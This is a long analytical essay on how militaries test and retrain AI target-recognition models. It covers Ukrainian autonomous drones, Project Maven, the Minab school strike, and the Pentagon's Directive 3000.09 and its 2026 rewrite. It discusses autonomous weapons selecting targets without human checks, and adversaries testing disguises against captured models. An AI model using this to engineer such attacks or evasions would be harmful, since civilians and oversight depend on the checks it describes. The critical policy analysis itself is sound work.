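Accounts of the Hornet also differ on who chooses the target. A Brave1 spokesman told RFE/RL that a human always authorises the strike. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War said that the drone can select its own target once it is over Russian-held territory, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*. The ministry's Avengers Labs announcement describes a common use in which a drone enters an assigned area, detects a target by itself and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". These accounts are compatible if the human authorises the mission or the area. Recognition errors would then be much more serious. A person who checks each target can reject a puddle or a civilian van that the drone has mistaken for a truck, but if the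 person has approved only the area, the drone will attack it.

Both sides have tested drones with no human check on the final target. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) recounts that a Ukrainian manufacturer has confirmed that ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut in 2024 with instructions to attack everything they encountered, and killed two Russian soldiers. It was a one-off test. Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has said that Ukraine is testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently.

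On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation that relied on Ukrainian experts and officials who had examined the wreckage. The drones had cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas, and none was transmitting. The examiners concluded that an operator had programmed the drone to fly to a place such as the petrol station, where it selected its exact target, perhaps a propane tank, from the types of object it had been trained to recognise.

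The model may therefore have done what its developers wanted. A better test of its accuracy would not have saved anyone if the operator had deliberately sent the drone to a petrol station, and nobody could call the drone back because it had no antenna. The Russians had also left the computer unencrypted, so Ukrainian experts could read its stored maps and see which kinds of target it looked for. An army that captures a working model can also test disguises on it until one works. Ukrainian firms encrypt their software to slow copying, which should also make such tests harder.

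### What soldiers' reports leave out

Sakharchuk argues that no AI system can succeed on the battlefield without direct contact with its users, because its limits are not obvious without training. This contact is arguably also the best available test of the system. No test range reproduces the mixture of jamming, weather, wrecks and deception at the front, and the enemy can use a new disguise before a test centre has copied it. The soldiers who see a failure first can describe it to someone able to fix it, as theories of innovation from below would predict.

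The collapse of interest in 2024 only partly supports the argument. Soldiers discovered within about three months that the cheap kits did not work, and stopped buying them. But Sakharchuk complains that they then lost interest in AI guidance generally, including better products. They could see that a drone had missed, but not whether the cause was the model, the installation or their own lack of training. An independent tester who compared the kits under the same conditions could have told them which to buy, and good guidance might then have reached the front sooner.

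Reports from the front are much weaker evidence about attacks on the wrong target. Delta records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit every day, according to the title of another ministry report. Units have a strong incentive to record hits, and often have a second drone to film them. If the software and the crew both mistook a civilian truck for a military one, the strike would probably enter the same record as a success. If annotators then used the video, the next model could learn to make the same mistake. AI also helps the annotators label frames, which adds to this danger because an older model's errors can enter a newer model's training data.

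Evidence that might correct the record is often on the other side of the front. ISW built a dataset of Russian FPV strikes on civilians from statements by Ukrainian prosecutors, police and emergency services, because they investigate such strikes rigorously. Russian developers are unlikely to learn much from these investigations. Ukrainian developers have the same problem with strikes in occupied territory, where the Russian authorities hold the bodies and vehicles.

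For May 2026, UN in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026) lists 1,973 civilian casualties in Ukrainian-controlled territory and 64 in Russian-occupied territory. Ukrainian attacks may well harm far fewer civilians, but casualties in occupied territory are also harder to verify. Russia reported 250 civilians killed and 1,596 injured on its territory in the first half of the year, according to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine (2026). These totals cover many kinds of weapon, so they cannot be used to work out how often AI guidance chose the wrong target.

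Ukraine already has much of what it would need to check retrained models better. Before a unit receives a retrained model, someone outside the firm could run the old and new versions on thousands of withheld frames of buses, farm vehicles and civilian trucks, and count the false alarms that only the new version raises. This takes computing time but no test flights, so it need not add more than a day to the retraining cycle. The ministry would have to ensure that the frames included enough civilian vehicles filmed in the places where the drones now operate.

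Checking actual strikes is harder. Reviewers from outside the unit could examine a random sample of recorded hits, with video from before the lock-on. If they found no wrongful strikes in 299 independent cases, the formula for failure-free trials shows that the rate could still be almost 1 per cent, or about 66 wrongful strikes a day at 6,600 daily hits. If they found none in 2,995 cases, there could still be six or seven a day. The sample would also miss attacks in which jamming cut the video before anyone could see what the drone hit.

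## Project Maven and the retraining of target-recognition models

In December 2017, the Pentagon was retraining Project Maven's vision models in a war zone. Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work had created the project that April because American drones over Iraq and Syria recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan of the US Air Force led it. The team listed 38 classes of object it wanted software to find, and its first models picked out people, cars and types of building for an analyst to check.

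Maven's staff avoided the Pentagon's slow process for writing new requirements. They searched a database of existing requirements for requests to automate work on drone video, then matched commercial software to those requests, according to *Evolution of Test and Evaluation in Future AI-Based DAF Systems* (2023), part of a National Academies study of how the Department of the Air Force (DAF) tests AI.

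### What the early accuracy figures measured

Defense One reported that a few days into the first trial, software analysing video from a small ScanEagle drone identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time. A little over a week into the trial, after a handful of updates, the figure was around 80 per cent.

The strength of the evidence for that improvement depends on how many separate objects the drone filmed. With 20 objects, the software would have gone from 12 right answers to 16. Two models that were each right 70 per cent of the time would differ by at least that much in about 22 per cent of such trials. The updates had also adapted the software to the places and conditions in which the team then measured it, so the 80 per cent is weak evidence of how it would have performed elsewhere. A rise from 60 to 80 right answers in 100 could also include up to 20 regressions, in which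 the updated software got wrong an object it had previously identified correctly.

In 2024 Bloomberg reported that soldiers in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, against about 60 per cent for Maven, whose score fell below 30 per cent in snow. Those models are now old, but a model's average accuracy can still depend on the weather. Suppose a model is right 70 per cent of the time on clear ground and 30 per cent in snow. Its average is 62 per cent if a fifth of the images show snow and 50 per cent if half of them do, so moving a unit north could lower the model's accuracy by 12 percentage points even if the software stayed the same.

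### Tests built for upgrades every few years

Shanahan later became the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. He explains in *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, why the services' test system, which he considers the best in the world, does not suit AI. The Air Force used to upgrade its command software in "blocks" every couple of years. Each block went through developmental tests, operational tests, a first fielding and then a wider one. AI updates may arrive within hours or days. A six-month test would take a quarter of a two-year block's life, but a model updated every week would change 26 times before the test ended.

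Shanahan argues that a model nobody updates becomes outdated and an adversary learns to corrupt it, until it is worse than having no AI. But he also thinks that rushing to field systems for fear of losing to China is risky, because their faults will then appear in battle.

He tentatively suggests moving some testing to the front. In wartime, he says, an update cannot always go back to a central facility, so a unit might have its own qualified AI tester, who would wear a special patch like a graduate of the Air Force Weapons School. This would be faster, but the tester would probably answer to the commander who needs the fix, and a unit in combat cannot run hundreds of realistic trials. It would be safer if the tester tested the update on a sealed set of images prepared elsewhere and also reported the result to someone outside the unit.

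The National Academies had examined the same problem at the Air Force's request in *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023). Under the traditional sequence, testing and development are complete once a system is declared fully operational. The committee was certain that a deployed model would meet conditions missing from its training data, so it wanted testing to continue after fielding. The report describes a cycle of monitoring, retraining and retesting much like the one in the Pentagon's later guidebook, in which testers try each new version under both the old conditions and the new ones.

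Few aircraft can support that retraining cycle unless they were designed for it, because their sensors must record data in a form developers can use and then send it back. Commercial retraining tools often assume a fast, constant connection to a data centre. Forward units may not have one, so the committee expected that some would need to retrain and retest models themselves and pass the results to a central manager later. Until then, neighbouring units could unknowingly run different versions, a situation that Snook's theory of practical drift predicts will cause accidents.

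The committee found that in 2023 the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for integrating, testing and sustaining AI. Maven was one of the few examples of AI integration the committee knew of, and its models were added to the Air Force's main intelligence network outside the normal acquisition process, when the network was already in service. Bypassing that process got the models to analysts quickly, but it also meant that there was no established programme for testing them.

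The committee found that nobody below the Secretary of the Air Force and the chiefs of the Air and Space Forces had enough authority to change this. A commander in the test organisation had become chief of AI test and operations in 2022, but could not make changes across the whole department. The committee therefore recommended a "champion", a general or senior civilian with the money and authority to do so. May Casterline, who co-chaired the study, told Federal News Network that this should be a single person with the "responsibilities, authorities and liabilities" for making testing more rigorous. Casterline works for Nvidia, which sells the computers that a larger test infrastructure would need, but the gap in authority is real regardless.

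A champion could settle which office tests what and make sure it has the money, which the F-35's reprogramming laboratory lacked. Someone else would still have to decide whether to release each update. The committee also wanted "radically deeper" integration among designers, testers and operators. That should help testers understand what they are testing, but it is in tension with Schmidt and colleagues' argument that testers should be independent of the program office and the contractor. An organisation can do both if testers work alongside developers every day while someone else keeps the independent test data and writes the final evaluation.

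### Soldiers and developers at the XVIII Airborne Corps

The best-documented example of such integration is Maven Smart System, which grew out of the original project. Palantir built the interface, which shows detections from several suppliers' models on a map alongside other intelligence and lets staff pass a target to a unit that can strike it. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology traced the system's development at the XVIII Airborne Corps in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024).

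From 2020 the corps held a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, in which soldiers used the system to find and engage targets. Developers watched them work, heard their complaints and changed the software, and the next exercise showed whether the changes had helped. Senior officers supported the effort and tolerated early failures. The corps could therefore discover what it wanted by using the system, instead of having to write requirements years in advance, as in a traditional programme.

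Early contact with users can also expose problems that don't appear in simulation. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives the example of an autonomous dogfighting program that easily beat a human pilot in simulation. When the Pentagon's research agency put the program in a real aircraft, the safety pilot kept switching it off, often because of the novel manoeuvres that had excited its developers.

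Probasco reports an estimate that about 20 people using Maven Smart System could do as much as a targeting cell of some 2,000 did in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But the estimate compares an exercise with a war, and it measures how much targeting work people completed, not how often they chose the wrong target. The corps also aspired to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. With 20 people, that would allow an average of 72 seconds of one person's time for each decision. Many decisions are easy and take less, but there would be little time to check whether a building is still used as its record says.

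Probasco's study is good evidence that close contact produced a system soldiers wanted, but weaker evidence that contact alone was responsible. The corps also had committed leaders, money and an unusually capable supplier, and there was no similar corps without these advantages to compare it with.

### Maven at its present scale

The system has since spread far beyond one corps. In May 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said it had more than 20,000 active users, over twice as many as in January. The Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's contract to almost $1.3 billion the same month. Developers can watch how each person in a group of 20 reacts to a change, but most of 20,000 users will never meet a developer. An update that suits an artillery staff may also confuse a naval one.

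In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a project from its January 2026 AI strategy to develop AI agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. Agents make it harder to know how old information is. For example, one agent might read an old record that lists a building as a barracks, a second might rank the building as a target, and a third might match it with a missile. Unless each agent passes on the date of the original record, the recommendation will look current to the officer who receives it, even though it relies on old information.

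### The strike on a school in Minab

Old information appears to have contributed to the worst known targeting mistake of the 2026 war with Iran. On 28 February, the first day of American and Israeli strikes, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* describes three missiles striking the compound in rapid succession. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers killed, whereas United Nations investigators counted 157 dead, including 123 children (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*).

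Findings from the American military's own inquiry have reached the public mainly through leaks. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) summarises press reports that, within two weeks, the inquiry had made a preliminary finding that the United States was responsible and had relied on outdated targeting data. Sources told the Washington Post, in a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that the initial investigation appeared to point to the US military, and the Post described the probable cause as an intelligence error on the target list. KEYT, an American television station, reported that the military had believed the site was a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. An official said the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

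Officials have conceded less on the record. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said on 19 May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. He also said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026), although investigators had already submitted findings to his command in April. An Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted in early July that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released the findings. Members of Congress demanded them later that month, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) described a plan to withhold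 the report until after the November elections.

In conclusions published in September, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. This is a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires. The finding covers the Minab strike and another on a sports centre in Lamerd. The New Indian Express' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) gives a combined toll of at least 178 civilians. The investigators judged that American forces had acted recklessly, according to Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026). They had written to Washington three times without reply.

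Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, an article for the campaigning site Antiwar.com, adds that the mission thought the United States had deliberately aimed at the school building and rejected the idea that a missile meant for the neighbouring military facility had gone astray. This does not contradict the American account, since planners can deliberately aim at a building because an old record wrongly lists it as part of a base.

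A more damaging claim remains an allegation. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, three anonymous sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development software had repeatedly warned users to re-verify the old intelligence, and that users had ignored the warnings for "expediency". If the sources are right, the software flagged the intelligence as possibly out of date, but the warnings did not stop users from proceeding.

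### Stale data and faulty updates

The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had examined AI models and data-processing programs among the possible causes of the strike. It also reported that Claude, Anthropic's language model, works with Maven Smart System to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. The leaked findings attribute the strike to old intelligence, not to a retrained model. AI could still have contributed, for instance by moving an old record up a list of targets faster than people could check it, but this has not been established.

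A faulty update makes a model wrong about things it previously got right. Stale data makes its answers wrong without any change to the software, because the world has changed since the data was recorded. Rolling back to an earlier version can fix a faulty update but not stale data, because the earlier version would read the same old record. A regression test could also miss stale data, since a model that called the school a naval base would pass if testers took their correct answers from the same database.

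Target records need checking often enough to keep up with changes at the sites. Suppose 1 per cent of the sites in a database change their use each year. After ten years without a check, about 9.6 per cent of the records will be wrong, or 96 in a list of 1,000 targets. If someone has checked every record within the past year, the expected number of wrong records is at most 10.

Checks of this kind compete for analysts' time. The New York Times reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency had historically given Iran's navy a lower priority than Iran's missiles, China or North Korea. President Trump then made the navy a top priority for attack. This may explain how planners came to rely on records that nobody had recently examined. The age of a record matters little while nobody plans to use it, so a sudden change in commanders' targeting priorities should prompt a new check of the records,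 even if the software hasn't changed.

Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. This is a sensible use of AI, because a model can compare old records with recent images of thousands of sites. But it can also miss a change, and it will need retraining. Testers should measure it on places that have changed use, including bases that became schools or clinics. Otherwise it might score well just because most buildings stay the same. If 1 per cent of the records were wrong, a model that approved every record would be 99 per cent accurate.

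Adding a human signature may not be enough either, a point witnesses made to Congress in September, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). An officer who sees only the old record and an image of an intact building has little reason to refuse. Under a stronger rule, the software would block any strike based on an expired record until someone had checked that record against a recent source. The block would sometimes delay a legitimate attack, so a commander might need the power to override it, but an override would at least leave the commander's name and reason on file.

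### What user feedback cannot measure

Close contact between users and developers helps them find problems that annoy users. An analyst notices when Maven draws a box around a shadow, and a targeting officer notices when a screen takes too long to load. But they, like Ukrainian drone crews, are unlikely to notice a wrong target that looks plausible.

Exercises could supply the missing error rate because the organisers can know what every target really is. Before a Scarlet Dragon exercise, an outside team could plant records of sites that have changed use and count how many the staff approve for attack. If the staff approved none of 299 independent cases, the formula for failure-free trials would give 95 per cent confidence that they approve fewer than 1 per cent of such records under those conditions. The organisers would have to hide the planted records among ordinary ones and keep the usual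 pace, because staff will catch more if they expect a trick or have ten minutes for each target instead of 72 seconds.

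## The Pentagon's rules for retesting a changed autonomous weapon

*DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* contains the Pentagon's main rules on when the armed services must retest an autonomous weapon they have changed, and when senior officials must approve it again. It took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a version from 2012.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group, but a model of tank is not. By these definitions, a Ukrainian drone that follows a truck its pilot has marked is semi-autonomous. A drone that attacks any military truck it finds on a stretch of road is autonomous, even if an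 officer has approved that stretch.

### Which weapons need senior approval

A new autonomous weapon normally needs approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the research under secretary's place. These officials check, among other things, that the weapon will complete an attack within the time and area its commander intends, and that it will stop or ask an operator if it can't. They also check that a monitoring system is in place to detect changes in the weapon's environment, input data and use.

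Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this review, including semi-autonomous weapons. Weapons that defend crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attack are also exempt if an operator supervises them and they engage only equipment, such as incoming missiles. Patriot would probably qualify for this defensive exemption, although it shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define that phrase or require a person to approve each target. A defence official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That is hard to reconcile with the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon as one that needs no operator after activation.

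### Which changes require a new review

A modified weapon needs both approvals again if it differs substantially from the approved one in its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures. The difference must also take the weapon outside the scope of the earlier approval, so a broad approval leaves more room for later changes. For example, retraining a drone to find fuel tankers would probably need a new review if officials had approved the drone for use against only three types of truck, but might not if they had approved it for use against military vehicles in general.

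A weapon can need a new review even if its software has not changed. A unit may need fresh approval if it moves a drone from open desert to a city, or if the enemy starts painting stripes on its trucks. This is sensible, but it lets the enemy influence when reviews are needed, and four senior officials can hardly review a drone every time the enemy changes how its vehicles look.

Much therefore depends on the word "substantially", which the directive does not define. The service that owns the weapon decides whether to submit it for review, and a working group drawn from several Pentagon offices advises if the service asks. The service has an obvious reason to call a change minor, because a change that a developer might finish in a week would otherwise need two rounds of senior review.

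Officials may not have to record why they decided that a modified weapon still falls within an earlier approval. Under the directive, acquisition officials must require a documented finding when a weapon qualifies for one of the exemptions, but there is no matching instruction for this decision. Outsiders cannot easily check these decisions either. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who declined to discuss the review process for any particular weapon.

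### What the services must retest

The testing rules in Section 3 of the directive cover more weapons than the senior review does, including semi-autonomous weapons and the defensive weapons exempt from that review. They apply however the Pentagon bought the weapon. After initial operational testing, every change must go through "appropriate" testing to ensure that critical safety features have not degraded. Testers should automate this work where they can and look for any new operating states.

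An operating state is a variable, or a set of variables, that describes the weapon's status. A simple drone might have five: transit, search, track, attack and return. Its state transition matrix would then have 25 entries, each showing whether the drone can go from one given state to another. If the drone must track a target before attacking it, the entry from search to attack is "no". If an update adds a sixth state, such as waiting on the ground beside a road, testers have to find out how the drone behaves in it. If an update lets the drone go straight from search to attack, DOT&E may order a new operational test of the whole weapon.

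These categories work well for software that engineers write by hand, but they can miss the effects of retraining. Retraining the drone's recognition model changes which objects make the drone move from search to track, without adding any states or new paths between them. A retrained drone that began to track school buses would therefore have the same five states and the same 25 matrix entries. Testers could fill the matrix with probabilities instead of yes-or-no entries, but then almost every retraining would change it, and the whole weapon might need a new test each week. The directive's definition refers to a system's "ability" to move between states, which fits yes-or-no entries better.

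For a retrained model, then, the main protection is the check on critical safety features, which the directive also leaves undefined. An abort command and a limit on the area of attack plainly count, but it is less clear whether the model's ability to tell a bus from an army truck does. If that ability is excluded, a retrained drone could pass the check while attacking more buses, as long as its abort command and boundary still worked. Including it would mean that nearly every retraining degrades a safety feature in some way, because even a better model usually makes some new mistakes, and somebody would have to decide how many to accept. Recognition ought to count for a weapon that chooses its own targets, since no operator will be there to reject a wrong one.

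Other clauses partly fill this gap. Each service must monitor its weapons for changes in design or environment that call for more testing, so that it can remain confident of avoiding "unintended engagements". That term covers force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to attack, so it would include the bus. But monitoring depends largely on reports from the field and, as in Ukraine, these reports seldom reveal a wrong target that looked plausible. The directive also sets no maximum error rate, only "acceptable levels" of unintended engagements, and leaves the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee work on minimum standards of reliability.

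Section 3 also makes fast updating a safety requirement. Testers must confirm that a weapon's algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". Before a weapon that needs senior review is fielded, officials must also verify that the service can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Speed mattered at Dhahran, where the Army already knew about the fault that disabled the Patriot battery and had written the correction. However, the directive sets no time limit for reprogramming or retesting, so a service could meet the requirement by showing that it can load a new model overnight, even if it needs a month to test one.

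### What the 2024 test manual adds

The Department of Defense's 2024 manual on testing AI-enabled systems gives more detailed procedures. The independent test data, which the developer never sees, must allow for erroneous inputs. The test set should also grow over time, which keeps it realistic but makes scores harder to compare. Suppose the approved version of a model scored 95 per cent on 1,000 images, testers add 500 harder ones, and a later version scores 92 per cent on all 1,500. Testers cannot tell whether the model has got worse until they also run the approved version on the new images.

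The program manager must write a plan that includes the criteria for triggering new operational tests after fielding. This is a weak point, because the program manager is also responsible for cost and schedule and may prefer criteria that are hard to meet. Test organisations can partly compensate through their own plans, which must state when, how and how often the developer trains the model, and which regression tests are needed. These plans must also describe how versions of the model and its data have changed, and how changes in performance relate to earlier tests.

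Once the weapon is in service, test organisations must make it possible to detect drift in good time. The manual allows a return to a "safer mode" as an alternative to rolling back to an earlier version. This is valuable when the enemy has already learned to defeat that version. For example, a drone could go back to attacking only targets that a pilot has marked.

The manual also mentions differential testing, in which testers run similar programs on the same inputs and investigate every case where the outputs differ. Comparing a retrained model with the approved one in this way would show how often they disagree, which limits how much worse the new model can be. But the manual gives differential testing only as an example of a modern technique and does not require it after each retraining.

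The manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, but the directive does not. A service that fields a weapon trained by reinforcement learning must therefore still retest it after a change, but the manual has no procedure for this. It is unclear whether the 2024 text is still in force. A presidential order of June 2026 called for new standard test methods for national security AI by early October.

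### Ten small retrainings

Neither document directly addresses minor changes that add up to a large one. Suppose senior officials approve a drone for attacking army trucks on open roads by day. On a withheld set of 1,000 images of civilian vehicles, the approved model wrongly flags 10 as targets, and the officials accept a limit of 20. The developer then retrains the model ten times, and each new version raises false alarms by about a tenth.

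| Version | What the retraining adds | False alarms per 1,000 civilian vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | – | 10 |
| 1 | Camouflage nets | 11 |
| 2 | Striped paint | 12 |
| 3 | Dusk | 13 |
| 4 | Snow | 15 |
| 5 | Trucks with trailers | 16 |
| 6 | Fuel tankers | 18 |
| 7 | Trucks parked beside houses | 19 |
| 8 | Army vans | 21 |
| 9 | Village streets | 24 |
| 10 | Army pick-up trucks | 26 |

At each step, the service could reasonably say that the new version does not differ substantially from the previous one. Yet version 10 attacks vans and pick-ups in villages, at dusk and in snow, and nobody with the authority to approve that has considered it. The model has also exceeded the limit on false alarms since version 8.

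Comparing each version only with its predecessor would also hide the decline statistically. A rise from 10 false alarms to 11 in 1,000 images is no evidence that a model has got worse, and neither is the largest single step, from 21 to 24. But two equally good models would produce a gap as wide as the full rise, from 10 to 26, only about 1 per cent of the time. The approved version's test results also lose their value gradually as the model changes. If each version disagrees with the one before on 2 per cent of images, version 10 could disagree with the approved version on as many as 20 per cent, or about 17 per cent if the changes fell at random and every answer were yes or no.

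The directive's review clause is fairly clear about which version to compare with. It refers to "the previously approved weapon system" and to the scope of what officials approved in the senior review. No senior review considered version 9 separately, so the scope is still that of the original approval. An official might argue that the original decision covered version 9, which would make it an approved version to compare version 10 with. If the original approval is the baseline, the drone needed a new review well before version 10, probably when the developer added fuel tankers or vans to its targets.

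The retesting clause is looser because it requires testers to ensure that safety features "have not been degraded" but does not specify which version to compare against. A test team that receives version 10 will naturally compare it with version 9, which is in service and which the developer has just changed.

It is also uncertain who would notice the total change. The crews would see a drone that finds more targets each month. The developer would know about every retraining, but has no duty under the directive to compare the result with the approved version. DOT&E sets standards for monitoring and can direct further tests, but it does not follow every drone from week to week. The senior officials will see the weapon again only if the service submits it. The service itself has to monitor changes and decide when they require more testing. A careful program manager there could spot the problem,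 but nobody has an explicit duty to add up the changes.

Each time the developer retrained the model, testers could run the new version and the approved one on the same withheld images, and the service would record any difference in the results. The service would need to keep the approved version and its settings in working order for as long as the drone remained in use. The images would also have to include the snow and the villages, because a test set that still showed only open roads by day could miss most of what had changed.

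### The order to rewrite the directive

President Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of defense 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and required yearly reviews after that. Under the memorandum, agencies must eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also carry out "rigorous" testing and evaluation. In *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, Freedberg (2026) describes the order as a sweeping revision of Biden-era guardrails. How far it loosens retesting will depend on how the Pentagon rewrites the directive.

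The memorandum already requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system on which American forces depend, or "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval. This should prevent a supplier from quietly replacing the model inside a weapon with its next release. It would also prevent the supplier from withdrawing a model it had found to be faulty, so the armed forces would need their own way to halt the system or roll it back.

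A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to object. Gallego (2026) argued that a hasty revision could lead to attacks on friendly forces and civilians, and doubted that 90 days was enough time to analyse the risks. He also warned that adversaries might provoke such accidents by manipulating systems the Pentagon had fielded too quickly, so that allies would close their bases or airspace to American forces. This is plausible, because an enemy who can disguise a truck from a recognition model may also be able to make something harmless look like a truck. Gallego asked how the Pentagon would limit the danger if it shortened testing, but none of his six questions deals specifically with weapons that change after approval.

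There is a reasonable case for revising the 2023 directive. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike is now itself a weapon system. The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so the Pentagon could treat software like Maven's as exempt, even though an error in it can send a missile to the wrong building. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favours a more limited update of the definitions.

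The pace of retraining is another reason to have a quicker review for medium-sized changes. The senior review suits a weapon that spends years in development, but a developer who retrains a model in a week cannot wait for two rounds of approval. If the only choice is between a full review and none, services will tend to call the change insubstantial and skip the review. A quicker review would be less thorough, but it might bring more of these changes to somebody's attention.

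The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new directive by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. In mid-August, its official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the January 2023 version with no amendments. (DoW stands for Department of War, the Pentagon's secondary name since September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.) The 2023 text, including its retesting clauses, therefore remains the public standard.

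The Pentagon is also reorganising the forces that will use these weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it plans a single headquarters for the military's drones, which should begin operating by 1 October 2027. The command's approved mission includes building uncrewed systems quickly and adapting them, and Hegseth wants it to have "service-like authorities". The 2023 directive generally makes the services responsible for testing and monitoring weapons, and combatant commanders responsible for using them as approved. A command that had both responsibilities would be judging its own changes, so the new directive will need to settle who checks them.

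### What Congress learns about waivers

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. The waiver clause does not cover Section 3, so a weapon that skips the review must still be tested, as must any later changes to it.

*National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, reproduced by AGORA, requires the secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any such waiver. The notice must describe the weapon, give the reason for the waiver and estimate how long it will last. Most of the notice must be unclassified, but the secretary can add a classified annex. Congress also extended the existing reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons to cover legal reviews.

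The duty applies to "any successor directive", so the Pentagon cannot escape it just by issuing a new one. But if a new directive no longer required senior review for some class of weapon, the Pentagon would have no waivers to report for that class. The law also does not cover a service's decision that a change is insubstantial. In the example of the ten retrainings, nobody asked for a waiver, so the committees would receive no notice.

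A bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026 would go further. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), it would write the directive's review process into law and set criteria for testing. It would also require weapons to record how they selected targets, and create a central database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. These records could reveal a gradual rise in false alarms that no single unit would notice. The bill would give much of the work to DOT&E, whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds. The House committee's version would leave more to the Pentagon, and Liang considered it uncertain whether the Senate provisions would pass.

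Writing the rules into law would not ensure that programmes follow them. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October GAO report in which officials acknowledged that AI projects do not always closely follow the Pentagon's own AI guidelines. GAO surveyed projects that included weapons for recognising targets and for seeing through camouflage, which are likely to need frequent retraining.

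## The Pentagon's 2026 drive to deploy new AI models within 30 days

The Pentagon's retesting rules cover weapons that a service has changed. In a six-page strategy issued on 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a timetable for a broader kind of change, in which the armed forces replace general-purpose AI models as soon as suppliers release better ones (Department of War, 2026). According to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), the strategy was one of three coordinated memoranda, which he followed with a speech on 12 January.

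### What the strategy orders

Hegseth directed the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which leads the department's AI work, to arrange with suppliers that their latest models can be deployed within 30 days of public release. Buyers must treat this as a primary criterion when choosing models. The department must be able to deploy a new model within 30 days, but units don't have to switch to it by then, so an office could still test it for longer.

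Other parts of the strategy discourage waiting. The CDAO reports every month on how fast seven "pace-setting projects" deploy their systems. They include Agent Network and GenAI.mil, a website meant to give some three million military and civilian staff access to commercial models. Each service and command also had to name at least three projects to follow these seven, and the CDAO ranks those projects by speed and impact. Future funding depends mainly on how much people use a system and on its "mission impact". None of these measures counts errors or regressions, although the CDAO could define mission impact to include them. Rosen's warning about measures of success applies here, because an office that judges itself by how fast it deploys systems will treat skipping a test as progress.

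Hegseth listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with the security authorisations that software needs before it can run on a military network. He told the under secretary for research and engineering to set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. He said in his speech that the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks" (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*).

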